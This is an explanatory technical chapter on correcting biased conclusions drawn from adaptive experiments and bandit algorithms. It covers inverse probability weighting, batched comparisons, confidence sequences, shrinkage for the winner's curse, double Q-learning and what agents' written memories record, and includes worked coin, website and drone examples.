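In medicine, adaptive rules can reduce the burden on patients by giving fewer of them the treatment that seems worse. Some burden remains because the earliest patients still face the most uncertainty. Informed consent, a limit on the number of people exposed, and a rule for stopping early can make it more acceptable, but stopping a trial early also leaves less evidence about the rejected treatment.

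## Corrections to what the agent concludes

People often don't ask how good each option was until an adaptive trial has ended. For example, a company that used a bandit rule to pick advertisements may later want to know how well each one worked, including those the rule dropped early. It may be too late to collect a fair sample, but an analyst can sometimes correct for how the rule collected the data. Similar corrections help an agent that reports a winner or records lessons for later use.

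### Weighting results by their chance of being collected

To illustrate the hot stove effect, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at most twice, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0. It makes the second toss with probability 0.9 if the first was heads and 0.1 if it was tails. The plain average of its tosses has an expected value of 0.40, although the true value is 0.50.

Inverse probability weighting divides each result by the chance the agent had of collecting it. The analyst adds up the weighted results and divides by the number of rounds, counting rounds in which the agent did not toss:

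weighted estimate = (1/rounds) × sum of (payoff / chance of choosing the option in that round)

The first toss was certain to happen, so its weight is 1. The second toss has a weight of 1/0.9 after a success and 1/0.1, or 10, after a failure.

| First toss | Second toss | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.225 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Success | Failure | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
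| Success | None | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure | Success | 0.025 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | None | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate averages 0.50, so the bias is gone. Of every ten agents that start with a failure, about one tosses again, and its second result counts ten times to make up for the nine that are missing.

However, one agent in 40 gets an estimate of 5, which is impossible for a success rate, and these estimates make up a quarter of the average. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is 0.69 for the weighted estimate and 0.19 for the plain average. An analyst with a single set of data would therefore usually do better with the plain average, even though it is biased.

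The agent has to record its probability of choosing each option when it chooses, because these probabilities depend on what it has seen so far. If an ε-greedy agent has two options and ε = 0.1, an analyst who does not know which option the agent rated higher in a given round cannot tell whether to divide that round's outcome by 0.95 or 0.05.

The chances must also be above zero. If the agent never tossed again after a failure, there would be no second tosses after failures to weight, and the weighted estimate would average only 0.375. The method therefore fails for greedy and UCB rules, which choose one option with certainty.

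### Reducing the variance

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, combine two ways to limit the damage from large weights. One is to start each round with a guess about the option's payoff and use the actual payoff only to correct it:

score = guess + (payoff − guess) / chance

If the agent did not choose the option in that round, the score is just the guess. An inaccurate guess does not cause bias as long as it uses only earlier data, but the corrections are smaller when the guess is accurate.

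The other step is to give less weight to rounds in which the agent was unlikely to choose the option. In the simplest version of these adaptive weights, a round's weight is proportional to the square root of the probability of that choice. A second toss after a failure then gets a weight of 0.32, compared with 1 for the first toss. The next table applies both steps to the coin, with a guess of 0.5.

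| Method | Expected estimate | Highest estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.50 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Weighting with a guess | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.41 |
| Weighting with a guess and adaptive weights | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.21 |

Adaptive weights bring back some bias, which fades in long experiments, but they make the estimate's uncertainty predictable. Without them, an option that starts well gets many trials and a precise estimate, while one that starts badly gets few trials and an imprecise one. The usual formula for a confidence interval fails on this mixture of precise and imprecise estimates. With square-root weights, every round contributes about the same variance.

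Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three options with a modified form of Thompson sampling. Intervals based on adaptive weights contained the true value about as often as they should. Ordinary intervals around the sample mean missed it far too often when the options were equal or nearly so. But the sample mean often had a lower squared error, especially when the options clearly differed. Adaptive weights are therefore more useful for constructing a reliable interval than for estimating the value.

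This reliability requires that the chance of choosing each option not shrink too fast, so during the experiment the agent has to try inferior options more often than it would under the rules with the lowest regret.

### Comparing options within batches

Many agents update their choices only after a batch of results, such as those from a week's visitors to a website, so the chance of choosing each option is fixed within a batch. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, use this to avoid weighting results by those chances. They compare the options within each batch, divide each difference by its standard error, and then combine the batches.

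This also helps when payoffs drift. Suppose two teaching methods are equally good, but students lose interest during a course, so the average score falls from 10 to 6. Method A happens to look better in the first batch, so the agent uses it more in the second.

| Batch | Students taught with A | Students taught with B | Average score with either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 6 |

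A's pooled average is lower than B's (7.4 versus 9.3) because most of A's students came late. Comparing A and B within each batch correctly shows no difference.

Zhang and colleagues prove that pooled averages also cause problems without drift if the options are equally good. The option the agent favours then depends on chance, and how often it chooses each one varies from one experiment to the next, even when the batches are very large. As a result, the usual tests too often find differences that don't exist. The same problem occurs in experiments of ordinary size when the options are almost equally good.

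In simulations with 25 results per batch, the batch method controlled false alarms better than adaptive weights up to about 300 results. Beyond 500 results, both were reliable, and adaptive weights were slightly better at detecting real differences as long as payoffs were stable. The batch method needs results from both options in every batch, so it also requires the agent to keep exploring.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

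An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the analyst decides in advance when to calculate it. Someone who checks after each tenth of the data has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one interval that excludes the true value, and would report a false discovery if they stopped there.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at the same time with a stated probability such as 95%. The analyst can therefore stop whenever they like. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple version for normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of 1:

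sample mean ± 1.7 × √([ln ln(2n) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)] / n)

where n is the number of trials and α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 trials, the interval is ±0.13, compared with ±0.06 for the ordinary one. A more elaborate version stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. But an interval twice as wide takes about four times as much data to shrink to the same width.

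Confidence sequences also work for data from a UCB rule. The intervals hold for every number of trials at once, so they remain valid however the agent chose how many trials to run. For ten options, an analyst can set α to 0.005 for each, which widens the interval after 1,000 trials to about ±0.15. All ten intervals then hold simultaneously with a probability of at least 95%, including the interval for whichever option looks best.

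To use a confidence sequence, the analyst does not need to know the probability of choosing each option, but does need a limit on how much the payoffs can vary. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) relaxes this requirement with approximate versions for large samples. The intervals are usually still centered on the sample mean, so they allow for its bias but do not remove it.

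### Using the choice rule to correct the estimate

Nie and colleagues remove much of the bias by accounting for the choice rule. Their conditional likelihood method estimates the true averages as the values that make the observed payoffs most likely, given the sequence of options the agent chose.

For example, suppose an agent abandons an option after two bad payoffs. It would probably have continued after two good ones, so an agent that abandoned the option is likely to have seen bad payoffs even if the option is good. This makes the payoffs weaker evidence against the option than they seem, so the method raises its estimated value.

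The method works only if the analyst knows the rule and the agent adds random noise to its scores while choosing. Without the noise, a tiny change in one payoff could switch the agent's choice, which makes the calculation unstable. The method therefore can't correct old data from a plain greedy agent.

Nie and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods in experiments of 8 to 40 rounds. One was inverse probability weighting, which they tested only with the ε-greedy rule. The other took two payoffs each time the agent chose an option, used one to guide later choices, and kept the other for the final estimate.

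| Method | Share of the original bias left | Squared error compared with the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | 1.6% to 18% | 40% to 99% |
| Separate payoffs for choosing and estimating | None in expectation | 101% to 135% |
| Inverse probability weighting | None in expectation | 244% to 399% |

Only the conditional likelihood method reduced both bias and squared error. Over 1,000 rounds with the greedy rule, it cut the squared error to about 1% of the original or less. The change in the calculation contributed, but much of that gain probably came from the added noise, which changed how the agent explored. Such accuracy takes hundreds of trials, and a plain greedy agent may stop trying an option after one or two.

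### The size of the bias under UCB rules

Until recently, theorists could usually prove the direction of the bias in common bandit rules but not its exact size. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated it for a family of UCB rules that score each option by

average payoff + f/√n

where f grows with the number of rounds. Suppose k options tie for best, and their payoffs have a standard deviation of σ. After many rounds, the expected error in each one's sample mean, measured in standard errors, is approximately

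−(σ/f) × (1 − 1/k)

The standard UCB rule uses f = √(2 ln t), where t is the number of rounds. If two options each succeed half the time, σ is 0.5, and the bias is about −0.058 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and still −0.048 after a million. It fades very slowly, but it is small enough that a one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 5.6%.

If one option is clearly the best, the bias in its estimated value is negligible. Inferior options remain slightly underrated, but this bias matters less than the uncertainty from having so few trials. These results do not cover the greedy rule, which explores too little.

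More exploration makes f larger and the bias smaller. But if at least one option is inferior, regret grows in proportion to f², so halving the bias this way quadruples the regret. An analyst can instead correct the estimate by adding the expected error back. This requires knowing σ and the number of tied options, but Wang and colleagues do not work out how to estimate them from the data.

Other recent work estimates how well the learning rule itself performs. A hospital might want to know how much reward an adaptive rule would earn if the hospital ran it again and the rule could make different choices. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator from the recorded data, runs the rule in it, and includes the simulator's uncertainty in the final interval.

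### Correcting an overrated winner

The simplest correction for the winner's curse is to measure the winner again and report only the new result, which is right on average. With ten options, this takes only one more trial. Retesting the top three and reporting the best of the new results would bring the problem back, because the analyst would again be picking the highest number.

When a retest is impossible, the analyst can use the Bayesian estimate described earlier to shrink the result towards the average true value of such options. With one measurement per option, the estimate's distance from that average is the measured distance multiplied by σu² / (σu² + σe²), where σu is the standard deviation of the true values and σe is the standard deviation of the measurement error.

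Suppose a firm tests ten website designs. The designs' true effects on sales average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. True differences between designs therefore account for 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, of the variance in measured effects, and shrinkage multiplies each measured effect by this fraction. On average, the winning design will appear to raise sales by 3.4 points, while its shrunk estimate and its true effect will both be 0.7 points.

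Shrinkage can also change which option the agent chooses if some options have better data than others. A design that gained 4 points in this test has a shrunk estimate of 0.8. Another that gained 2 points, but in a larger test with an error of 0.5 points, has a shrunk estimate of 1.6 and is the better choice.

The correction's accuracy depends on how well the firm knows the effects of typical designs. If the firm assumed that these effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, but the actual figure was 0.5, it would estimate the winner's effect at 0.63 points on average when the true effect was 0.19. Records of many past tests can help the firm set its assumptions, provided the records include the failures.

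### Double estimators

An agent can also avoid the winner's curse by using one set of data to pick an option and another to value it. Hado van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), applied this idea to reinforcement learning. The program keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each experience. To update table A, it uses

new target = reward + γ × (B's estimate of the next action that A rates highest)

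When the program updates table A, a lucky error in A may affect which action it picks, but does not inflate the value it uses, because that value comes from table B. Updates to B work the same way with the tables reversed. The program can still use both tables to decide what to do.

Van Hasselt tested this on roulette, with 170 kinds of bet and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses an average of about 5 cents per dollar. After 100,000 rounds of updates with the usual shrinking step size, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, because each update passed on the highest of 171 uncertain estimates. Double Q-learning approached the right values much faster.

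The double estimator can instead underestimate the value of the best option. B's estimate is right on average for whichever option A picks, so the result is too low on average if A sometimes picks an inferior one.

Suppose an agent measures each of two options twice, with an error of 1 standard deviation each time. The plain method averages each option's two measurements and reports the higher average. The double estimator picks the option with the higher first measurement and reports that option's second measurement.

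| True gap between the options | Bias of the plain method | Bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| 2 | +0.01 | −0.16 |

The double estimator is better only when the options are close. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that its bias can exceed the bias it is meant to correct, and explains that no method is unbiased in general. An underestimate can still be the safer error. If a developer wants to show that a new program beats an old one, the result is more convincing when the new program wins with an underestimated score than with an overestimated one.

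The correction also depends on the two sets of estimates having separate errors. In Double DQN, a widely used version for neural networks, the current network picks the action and an older copy of that network estimates the action's value. Both were trained on much of the same experience, which may help explain why some overestimation remains.

### What a written memory should record

AI agents that write lessons for themselves usually record a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Including the evidence would let a later reader check the conclusion. For example, the record could state that tool A had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and tool B in 145, so the agent chose A with probability 0.95. It could also state that A then failed with a temporary error and that nothing needs to change.

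Such a record contains four items, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Item | Error it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials and results | Giving one result more weight than a long record | Not tested separately, because every model in Nakayashiki's experiment saw these numbers |
| What the agent knew beforehand | Blaming a sound decision for bad luck | Tested as a note in the writing instructions, which reduced the error |
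| Chance of having chosen the option | Treating a lopsided sample as a fair one | Not tested |
| Permission to conclude nothing | Inventing a lesson from chance | Tested only together with another change, and the combination reduced the error further |

Before the experiment, Nakayashiki set a standard for how much a change in the instructions should reduce harm. Neither of the two changes met it for every model that chance failures had misled. Keeping the number of trials is not enough either, since the misled models had those numbers.

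An analyst who knew how likely an agent was to choose each option could apply inverse probability weighting to the agent's memories. A language model that only names a tool does not provide this probability, but a separate program that chooses by a known random rule could record it automatically.

### Missing drones

Agents may also need to correct for results that never reach them. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which language models design drones. The model divides protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. Before submitting a final design, it can send out up to 200 drones in ten groups, but it sees damage only on the drones that return. The game then tests the final design on 1,000 drones.

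In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Bad weather breaks some antennas, and those drones are more likely to survive. Most returning drones therefore have damaged antennas, and someone who sees this might decide to protect the antenna better, which would cause more losses.

The best of 30 models averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 52% for designs chosen at random and 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, for the best possible designs. To find out how much the missing drones mattered, Chen and colleagues used balanced sampling to remove the selection bias from the data.

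| How the model worked | Survival with selection bias | Survival with balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Experimented over several turns | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Received all the data in one prompt | 65.4% | 72.6% |

So better data improved survival by 7 to 9 points, and the rest of the gap to the best designs must have other causes. In 74% of the antenna sessions examined, the model tried at most two settings for at least one part. In about 10%, it found a good antenna setting but submitted a worse one.

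Chen and colleagues suggest that selection bias does more harm over several turns because a biased first impression leads to designs that produce more biased data. This would fit the learning loop, but the evidence is weak because the two effects differ by only 1.5 points and the two setups also differed in their tools and instructions. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

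### What no reweighting can repair

If the agent never tried an option, the analyst can only estimate its payoff from similar options, by assuming how they are related. A few early trials help only slightly. Hadad and colleagues point out that if an agent stops trying an option after finitely many trials, the estimate of that option's payoff will not converge on the truth, however much data the agent gathers from the others.

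Reweighting also doesn't show whether the agent has credited the right action. Suppose a manager cuts maintenance, which raises profit this year and causes breakdowns next year under a successor. If the records credit each year's profit to that year's policy, a perfectly weighted average will still favour the cuts. Weighting can separate the effect of a new sales method from that of a boom, but only if the firm sometimes used the old method during the boom and recorded how likely it was to do so.

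Reweighting also does not show how well an option would work with practice. A weighted average of early results from an unpractised method is a fair estimate of how well it works without practice, and comparing that estimate with the results of a practised method causes a competency trap. Similarly, if an agent grades its own answers too leniently, reweighting will give a precise estimate of its grades, which overstate its accuracy.

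The right correction therefore depends on which distortion is at work.

| Distortion | Condition that produces it | Warning sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove effect | The agent tries an option less after bad results | The lowest estimates rest on the fewest trials | Keep exploring, and weight results by their recorded chances |
| Incomplete learning | The agent stops exploring too early | An option has had no recent trials, and the evidence against it is thin | A UCB rule or Thompson sampling |
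| Competency trap | Options improve with practice | A new method is still improving when its trial ends | A protected trial, judged by the latest results |
| Superstitious learning | Results depend little on the action, or other things change at the same time | Nearly everything succeeds, or nearly everything fails | Random assignment, and judging decisions by what was known beforehand |
| Winner's curse | The agent picks the highest of several uncertain estimates | The winner does worse when tested again | Fresh data, shrinkage or a double estimator |
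| Stopping after good results | The agent ends a test once an option looks good | Successful tests are unusually short | A confidence sequence, or a sample size fixed in advance |
| Overlooked rare losses | Serious losses are too rare to appear in a small sample | A perfect record from few trials | More trials where failure is affordable, and records of near-misses |
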